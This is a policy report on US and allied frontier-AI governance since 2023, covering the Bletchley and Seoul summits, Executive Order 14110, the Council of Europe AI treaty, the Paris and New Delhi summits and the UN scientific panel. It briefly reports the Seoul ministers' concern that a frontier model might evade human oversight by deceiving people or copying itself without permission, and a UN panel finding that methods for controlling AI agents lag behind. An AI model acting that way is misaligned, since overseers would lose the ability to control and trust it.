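# US and allied rules for frontier AI after Washington turned away from multilateral commitments

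## What governments had agreed on frontier AI by the end of 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology. A few companies, most of them American, develop these models and sell access to them in many countries, so one country's rules soon matter in the others. Until the end of 2024, the United States helped write most international commitments on frontier AI. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, it has refused some commitments, opposed others and narrowed those it stayed in. Its allies have meanwhile delayed, softened or enacted their own rules.

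Governments were slow to take up the concern behind these commitments. In the United Kingdom, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), warnings of catastrophic harm from advanced AI began around 2012, while regulators concentrated on bias and discrimination. In 2018 a House of Lords committee still judged many of the hopes and fears about AI to be "out of kilter with reality", though it proposed that London host a global summit on AI ethics. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed attitudes. Within a year the UK government had founded an AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to test advanced models and study their risks, and had invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park. Diplomacy suited the UK, which, as the paper points out, has neither Washington's direct influence over the AI industry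 nor the EU's power to shape markets.

### The Bletchley Declaration

At the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed a declaration. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the definition changes as the technology advances. The signatories were concerned about deliberate misuse and about models that do not act as humans intend, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said countries should act together because many of the risks cross borders and nobody fully understood what the models could do.

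The governments made modest promises. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. The declaration contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and the governments added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. That clause probably helped Beijing, Washington and Brussels accept the same text, but it also means that hardly any later policy could count as a breach.

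On the second day, a smaller group went further and backed cooperation on testing advanced models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. China was not in this group. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give UK AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This single press report does not establish what the companies did afterwards, but UK AISI had no power to make them provide access sooner.

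### The Seoul statements and the companies' commitments

South Korea and the UK hosted the follow-up to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the version published by the Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders' text, names the same ten countries and the EU that had backed safety testing at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI. That November, AI safety institutes launched a network in San Francisco based on the declaration's annex on safety science.

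Ministers issued a separate statement on the second day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), countries recognised in the statement that a frontier model might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and committed to working with companies on safeguards. Chinese officials took part in that day's discussions, but China's name is not on the leaders' declaration.

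The more specific promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more joined by February 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures its models' risks, at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable, and what it does as a model approaches that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

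This promise is demanding on paper, but the company does not make it to any specific party. Each signatory writes its own framework and judges its own compliance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report on AI safety for the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

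### Executive Order 14110

For a time, the United States had an executive order on AI, which was firmer than a promise. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government and cannot create powers that Congress has not granted. Most of this one told federal agencies how to use and oversee AI.

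One part applied to private developers, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president call on industry for national defence. Developers of the largest new models had to report to the federal government on their training runs and how they protected them, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company guarded them against theft, and on what happened when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any known model had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The government would learn what was coming, but officials gained no power to block a release.

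President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He needed no vote in Congress because Congress had never written the reporting duty into law.

### The Council of Europe convention

The same gap in US law shaped the only treaty of the period. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Marcu (2024), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, calls it the world's first binding treaty on these matters. It applies to AI generally, not specifically to frontier AI. The Council of Europe's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a welfare office's fraud detector as well as a chatbot.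 A state that ratifies must apply its human rights obligations to AI from design to retirement, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system significantly affects, and assess risks on an ongoing basis.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws partly on interviews, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. US negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, because Congress was still debating AI legislation and the administration could not go beyond existing law. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the US position, which largely prevailed.

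On national security, the Biden administration sought broader coverage than the European Commission did. US officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, so that governments that abuse such uses could not join without giving them up. They had China in mind. The Commission had no mandate to agree to this, because EU member states had just insisted on a security exemption in the EU's own AI Act. The treaty included the exemption too.

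As a compromise on companies, Article 3 obliges each party to address the risks of private AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but lets it choose the means. So far, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU that it will do so through its AI Act. The treaty therefore adds little to existing law for frontier developers in Europe. Companies seem to have expected this, as Hoxtell reports that their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups warned that a treaty without firm duties for companies would be largely symbolic.

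The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. The United States, the UK, the EU and seven other states signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including all three from members.

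The entry for the United States shows only a signature, which carries a limited duty. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The article also cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing, but if the treaty entered into force, a conference of its parties would start to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it, which may be one reason why so few have hurried to ratify it.

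### What was binding and what was not

Accounts of the US turn often run together four kinds of instrument.

- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, under international law. The Framework Convention is one, once it enters into force.
- A statute binds people and companies within a legislature's reach, and courts or regulators enforce it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the example here (strictly an EU regulation, with the same effect).
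- A standard is a technical specification from an expert body. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract makes them.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a clear case.

Executive Order 14110 was different from all of these. It had legal force, but only until a president chose to revoke it.

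Most international agreements on frontier AI by the end of 2024 were voluntary, including those reached at Bletchley and Seoul, the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima Process for developers of advanced AI, and the UN General Assembly's resolutions. The United States therefore had very little to leave in a legal sense. The Bletchley Declaration has no membership to give up, and the United States could not withdraw from a treaty it had never ratified.

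Hoxtell grants that voluntary frameworks carry some normative weight and give later regulation something to build on. These frameworks depend on governments continuing to take part, fund the work and press companies to keep their commitments. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, can apply more of that pressure than any other country.

### Five forms of withdrawal

"Withdrawal" is therefore too blunt a word unless it comes with its form. Five forms cover the US acts since January 2025:

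1. Leaving a body. A government gives up its membership or seat. This requires an organisation with members, which rules out a summit declaration.
2. Refusing to sign a text. Other governments adopt a statement and one keeps its name off. It may have helped to draft the statement, it may attend the next meeting, and its earlier signatures stand.
3. Voting against a text. This happens where states vote, above all at the UN. It puts opposition on the record, but a majority can adopt the text anyway.
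4. Staying while narrowing the agenda. A government keeps its seat and uses it to shrink or redirect the work. This is the hardest form to prove, since other members may want the same change.
5. Ceasing to carry out a commitment. The government's name stays on the text while it drops the measures that gave the promise effect.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 can be called a retreat from the Bletchley Declaration, but not a violation of it. At Bletchley the United States agreed to an agenda that included more transparency from frontier developers, and the order's reporting requirement was the only compulsory means it had of pursuing that goal. But the order was a domestic measure, and the declaration left each government free to choose its own methods. The fact that the United States has not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention is weaker evidence of a retreat. Nineteen other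 signatories, including the UK, Canada and Japan, have not ratified it either, and non-ratification alone does not show that the United States has withdrawn from the treaty any more than they have.

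## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the US case against global AI governance

On 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, France hosted the summit that followed Bletchley and Seoul, with India as co-host. The French deliberately changed the name to the AI Action Summit, and the summits' move away from safety was partly their choice. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about investment and adoption more than risk. He also wanted a much bigger event. The UK had capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

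### The Paris statement

The closing text is titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quotes its priorities, which include AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Although that list includes "safe", CSIS found that safety as a subject had more or less vanished from the official documents. The signatories agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform and incubator, set up a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and pay more attention to AI's environmental impact, but they made no substantial environmental commitments.

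None of this was legally binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note dated 4 February, lists the EU's endorsement as approval of an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The date also suggests that, about a week before the leaders spoke, governments knew roughly what they would be signing.

China, India, Canada and the EU signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Counts of the signatories vary because some governments signed late. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on the day, and CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs.

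### Opposite reasons for refusing

Neither government explained itself at first. A UK spokesperson then told the Financial Times, in remarks CSIS quotes, that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Days later, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with that explanation.

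US officials reportedly disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. An unnamed White House official gave NPR a different reason, saying it would be "inappropriate" to sign before the president had his own AI action plan (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). That plan appeared in July 2025. A year after the Paris summit, Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* still described the United States as outside the Paris statement, so timing was probably not the whole objection.

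Some of the people most worried about advanced AI also opposed the Paris statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's risks, urged governments not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A government could therefore have declined to sign because it wanted either less AI governance or more.

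### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance gave the American position in his first speech abroad. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the leaders that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, and that AI safety had been the subject "a couple of years ago". He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", with the United States as the partner of choice, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off. He also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship, and that policy would favour workers, whom AI would make more productive but not replace.

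His detailed complaints were about European laws that predate the AI Act, which he did not name. He attacked the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. He said the administration would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Vance asked for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, and said the United States neither wanted nor needed to act alone. He ended by saying that opportunity should come first but that some safety concerns remained, a caveat that coverage of the speech often leaves out. He left before European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke. She too talked mostly about growth, and announced a plan to bring €200 billion of public and private money into European AI.

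### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The third of its three pillars covers diplomacy and security. The government's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, lists exporting American AI to allies and partners first under that pillar, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies second. Three more headings concern export controls and aligning them with those of other countries, and the last two concern biosecurity and the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks.

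The administration's planned form of withdrawal was to stay in the international bodies and redirect their agenda. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarises the pillar as a call for US officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies by arguing vigorously for American approaches to governance.

The administration wants American agencies to assess the dangers of frontier models, but it does not want an international body to decide how to respond to them. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, in the copy published by ETO AGORA (2025), ends by calling for national security evaluations of AI by security agencies, research institutions and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

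China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that Beijing wants a consensus-based framework anchored in the UN, with coordination on risk testing and incident response, while Washington wants an alliance built around American infrastructure and norms.

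### The New Delhi declaration

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both the United States and the United Kingdom signed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint (2026) lists them as endorsers along with China, Russia, France, Germany and Japan, and Brookings adds that every G7 country endorsed it.

The totals again need care. On 21 February, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations; some headlines reported this as 88 countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an entry on an Indian public information portal, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

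The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". They include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science and skills development. The text describes secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust and stresses respect for national sovereignty, which would have suited Washington. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* calls the contents voluntary principles. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities across borders. On those accounts, signing would not require a government to change its laws or report to anyone.

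### Kratsios on global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, he gave the bluntest statement of the American position so far: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He presented this as a position the administration had already taken many times.

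He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He welcomed the summits' successive name changes but thought they might be only cosmetic, and he complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keep up "a general atmosphere of fear".

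Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that public trust depends on frameworks that safeguard the public interest, some of them regulatory, and that the administration was working with legislators on a national framework. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, made by updating existing law. He objected to making rules at the global level and to rules that start from speculative risks.

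This went further than Vance, who in Paris had wanted international regimes friendly to industry. Kratsios offered industry-led standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), along with financing and technical help for countries that buy American technology under the American AI Exports Program.

His government's signing of the New Delhi declaration was consistent with his position, because the text falls on the symbolic side of his own division of international efforts and signing it conceded nothing. Courtesy may also have played a part. The United States had recently agreed on an AI Opportunity Partnership with India, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, and a public refusal would have embarrassed the host. The public record does not show which reason mattered more.

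### The claim that safety rules protect incumbents

In Paris, Vance said that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already lead the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit from a proposed safety rule. Kratsios made the same point in New Delhi, saying that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". As in other industries, compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and documentation, which a large company can spread over much more revenue than a start-up can. Vance cited the GDPR, whose costs he said had led some smaller firms to block European users.

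Vance gave no figures, and the GDPR is a poor comparison for frontier AI rules. It covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, but a rule for frontier AI can be limited to cases above a certain size. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had such a threshold, which was far too high to affect the start-ups and graduate students he said he wanted to protect.

Newcomers also face obstacles even without regulation. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the Action Plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri names access to computing power as one of the biggest. The administration partly agrees, since the plan recommends a better market for computing power on the grounds that start-ups cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud providers often require.

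Vance's suspicion about motives has some basis. Amodei, who runs one of the leading developers, wanted more from Paris on risk. But business opinion varied. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech and shared his concern about excessive regulation. A rule that would profit an incumbent may also still prevent harm. The claim that rules benefit incumbents is plausible for badly designed rules, but neither speech contains evidence that it holds for rules with a high threshold.

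### The claim that international bodies are open to Chinese influence

There is good evidence that China is active in these bodies. According to the Atlantic Council, Beijing has built ties with emerging economies through open-source technology and joint work on digital governance, including co-written submissions to the UN's Global Digital Compact. The administration's Action Plan also cites attempts by Chinese companies to shape technical standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

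But China's activity does not show that it controls the results, since any member state can send in a submission. The claim that Chinese influence has turned the results against American interests is harder to support, and needs a specific clause in a specific text as evidence. Washington's signature in New Delhi is also hard to reconcile with the broader argument, because China endorsed the same declaration and Washington evidently did not regard that as disqualifying.

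Gregory Allen, who leads work on AI at CSIS, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He told NPR, in Shivaram's report, that if the United States drops safety and security issues altogether, China gets an opportunity to lead on them. The Paris statement, which China signed and the United States did not, is only a small illustration of this forecast. The Council of Europe negotiations, where American officials kept negotiating and got most of what they wanted, offer better support.

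The Action Plan's instructions are closer to Allen's view than to a policy of staying away, because a government has to take part in a body to counter anyone's influence there. The evidence supports the premise about China reasonably well, but it is a weak argument for leaving or boycotting one.

### The claim that speed is a security interest

The Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues, roughly, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. On this view, regulation slows companies down, so a country that regulates heavily risks its security as well as its growth. Vance put it more crudely in Paris, where he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but power stations and chip factories would.

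The first step has some support, because the competition is real and a country with a close rival has reason to care about delay. Caleb Withers, another CNAS commentator, judged in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were more capable and more widely used than American ones.

The second step is much weaker when applied to global governance. No international agreement on frontier AI had placed an enforceable limit on an American developer, and the industry had hardly suffered, judging by Kratsios's own figures, which had the four largest US AI companies planning to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The argument is stronger against binding law, such as the AI Act or a future treaty, but it doesn't show what harm a statement like the one at Paris would have done.

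National security can also be a reason to do more about safety. The UK refused the Paris text partly because it paid too little attention to national security, and the Action Plan calls for evaluations of frontier models on national security grounds. CSIS argues that the models' capabilities and risks had both grown enormously since Bletchley, and that the need for guardrails had grown with them. The real disagreement is over how long testing and safeguards delay a developer and how much damage they prevent. Neither Vance nor Kratsios estimated the delay or the damage prevented.

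### The claim that allies should adopt American technology

The Action Plan says that the United States must "ensure our allies are building on American technology". In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as good for the allies' own independence. He argued that no country can build every layer of AI technology by itself, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and that a government that waits until it can will fall behind. He said governments should buy the best available components now, run them on their own soil with their own data, and let their national companies develop alongside. American firms, he said, would build the infrastructure and hand it over.

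Part of this is hard to dispute, because full self-sufficiency is out of reach for nearly every country and foreign demand for American AI is large. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading US platforms are outside the United States. He also claimed that American products beat their competitors in almost every application, citing industry benchmarks that he did not name.

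The Atlantic Council considers it reasonable for other governments to worry that buying a system built entirely on US technology would leave them dependent. It also reports a fear in Europe and elsewhere that Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic concession. In the CNAS edition, Chilukuri sees a tension between the United States announcing a bid for dominance and asking allies to rely on it. He writes that foreign governments already fear Washington will use its leverage in technology as it has in trade.

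Vance had raised a more general version of this worry himself in Paris, where he warned that buying cheap equipment such as cameras and 5G networks from authoritarian states lets them dig into a country's information infrastructure and seize it. An ally may trust Washington far more than Beijing, but a dominant American supplier would also have leverage over it.

So far the fear has had limited effect on what governments buy. In early 2026 the Atlantic Council judged that a shift of public contracts from American to local suppliers was still more a risk than a reality. It recommends combining American and allied technology, partly because allies are stronger in some areas where the United States is weak, such as chip manufacturing. Kratsios would not necessarily object, since he also promised room for partners' own companies. But an assurance in a speech cannot resolve his disagreement with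 his critics over who could switch the combined system off.

### What the signatures and refusals changed

There is little sign that signing the Paris summit statement changed how governments later behaved. The EU signed, and the European Commission later proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, while the UK refused to sign and put off its promised AI bill. The Atlantic Council describes a general shift among US partners away from new oversight and towards economic growth, with Canada and Singapore among its examples. Both groups moved in much the same direction, for reasons that had more to do with their economies than with the statement.

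The Biden order was gone before the Paris summit, so the US refusal there announced a policy change that had already happened. It cancelled nothing agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. Many of the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by the Paris summit, as CSIS reports, though none chose to present its framework there.

The refusal showed other governments that Washington would not endorse a text on inclusion and multilateral cooperation, even one that imposed no obligations. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, in favour of work through the UN and other existing bodies. However, they cited the lack of tangible results as their reason, and India still held its summit.

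The United States took on no new duty by signing the New Delhi declaration, and the programmes that Kratsios announced that week did not depend on it. The signature did not amount to a return to the multilateralism of 2023 and 2024. The United States had also remained in the summit process after refusing to sign in Paris, sending a senior delegation to the next summit. Kratsios's speech is probably a better guide than the signature to what Washington does when a text would create an institution, as at the UN, where the United States has voted against AI measures.

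## The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United States voted against the proposed members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and eight days later Kratsios complained in New Delhi about the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up both bodies on 26 August 2025. It had decided to do so in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology attached to the UN's Pact for the Future. The panel writes reports, and the dialogue is an annual meeting. Because neither can make rules for AI, much of the dispute is about what they might lead to.

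### What the two bodies can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel publishes an annual summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, plus shorter briefs on particular themes. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass.

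The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 panel members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must consider government nominations and balance the list by region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. For the first panel, he chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

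The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The agenda is broad and includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and poorer countries' lack of computing power. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

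The resolution gives the panel and the dialogue no power to test a model, inspect a company or demand information from one. The panel works from existing research. Neither body may cover military AI. The UN Secretariat must support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations. They may not last long, as the Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

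Under one clause, the dialogue could lead to a negotiated text. In 2027 the co-chairs are to hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which would feed into the review of the compact. These understandings would not be law, but they would carry more weight than a summary by the co-chairs because governments would have negotiated them.

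### From sponsor to opponent

In 2024 the United States was a leading advocate of UN work on AI. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted that March. In December, as president of the Security Council, it convened a meeting on AI that the United Nations listed as a "signature event" of the presidency. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. The British diplomat James Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in AI governance, citing the resolution as an example.

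The Trump administration let the resolution founding the panel and the dialogue pass. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means only that no member asked for one. The United States was willing to stand alone on another matter that morning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Washington later objected to the two AI bodies, but it did not oppose the resolution that founded them when it had the chance.

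Four weeks later, at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Kratsios openly rejected "all efforts" by international bodies to govern AI centrally, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* treats this as a sharper change than the refusal to sign in Paris, because American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at the time of that refusal. It also contrasts Kratsios's position with those Washington took under Biden and in Trump's first term.

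That week Trump also proposed to the General Assembly that AI should help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. He was thus willing to use AI to enforce an international agreement, but did not want one that governed AI. The United States (2025) made the same distinction in a statement for a UN disarmament debate that October. It predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, but called efforts to control AI itself through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

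### The 66 organisations and UNESCO

In a memorandum on 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the reason is that they no longer serve American interests. For some entries, withdrawal means leaving the body, but several of the UN entities are departments or offices with no membership to give up. The memorandum therefore defines withdrawal from the UN entities as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

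The withdrawal list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes seven organisations whose work touches on AI or cyber policy, but none that deals mainly with AI.

| Organisation on the list | Connection with AI or cyber policy |
|---|---|
| Freedom Online Coalition | Governments that promote human rights on the internet |
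| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Helps countries improve their cybersecurity |
| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats | Studies attacks that mix methods such as hacking and disinformation |
| UN Conference on Trade and Development | Works on technology in developing countries |
| UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs | Supports the science and technology forum alongside which the dialogue meets in 2027 |
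| UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination | Brings together the heads of UN agencies; the UN's inter-agency working group on AI belongs to its structure |
| UN University | Conducts research, some of it on AI |

The Chief Executives Board probably matters most for the new bodies, because the founding resolution relies on the inter-agency working group to help support them, though even this connection is indirect.

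The list omits the central organisations, including the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications and hosts the annual AI for Good summit. It also omits the panel and the dialogue, but this is weak evidence of Washington's view of them, because the US had no membership in either to end. Governments have no seats on the panel, and the dialogue is open to every UN member. The list does include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a scientific body whose members are governments.

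UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is absent because Washington had already decided to leave it. NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026) counts this as the third American exit from the agency. The State Department announced the decision in July 2025, and the withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, when the United States was also outside the organisation. By leaving again, Washington gives up its place in discussions of how countries apply that recommendation.

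Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) finds the symbolism of the 66 withdrawals obvious but their practical effect hard to measure, since the administration was already disengaging from at least some of the organisations. The direct effect on frontier AI looks small.

### The vote on the panel's members

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 nominees for the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian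 aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything and whose mandate does not even allow it to prescribe policy. The argument about competence is more serious, because the UN Charter does not mention AI and the Assembly tends to add bodies to an already crowded organisation. But the United States itself had brought AI to the Assembly less than two years earlier.

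America's allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, Newsday reports. Cyprus welcomed the appointments on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. Ukraine, one of the 15, supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee who, it said, helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The UK urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

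Only 121 of the 193 members voted or abstained, so 72 took no recorded position. Absences are common at the UN and need not signal sympathy with Washington, but 117 votes are still only a majority of the membership. The United States did not boycott the session. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN's administration.

### The first dialogue in Geneva

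The dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United States took part at a lower level than in New Delhi. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its participation as "working level". Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. For the EU, a senior Commission official asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

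The panel presented a preliminary report five months after it was appointed. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the findings, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Governments face a dilemma, according to the report, because they need evidence before they act but clear evidence may arrive too late. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

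IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means money, skills and access to computing for countries that lack them. China had asked the panel in February to treat it as a core issue. Many states may therefore value the UN process mainly as a way to gain a share in the technology, and less as a way to control frontier models.

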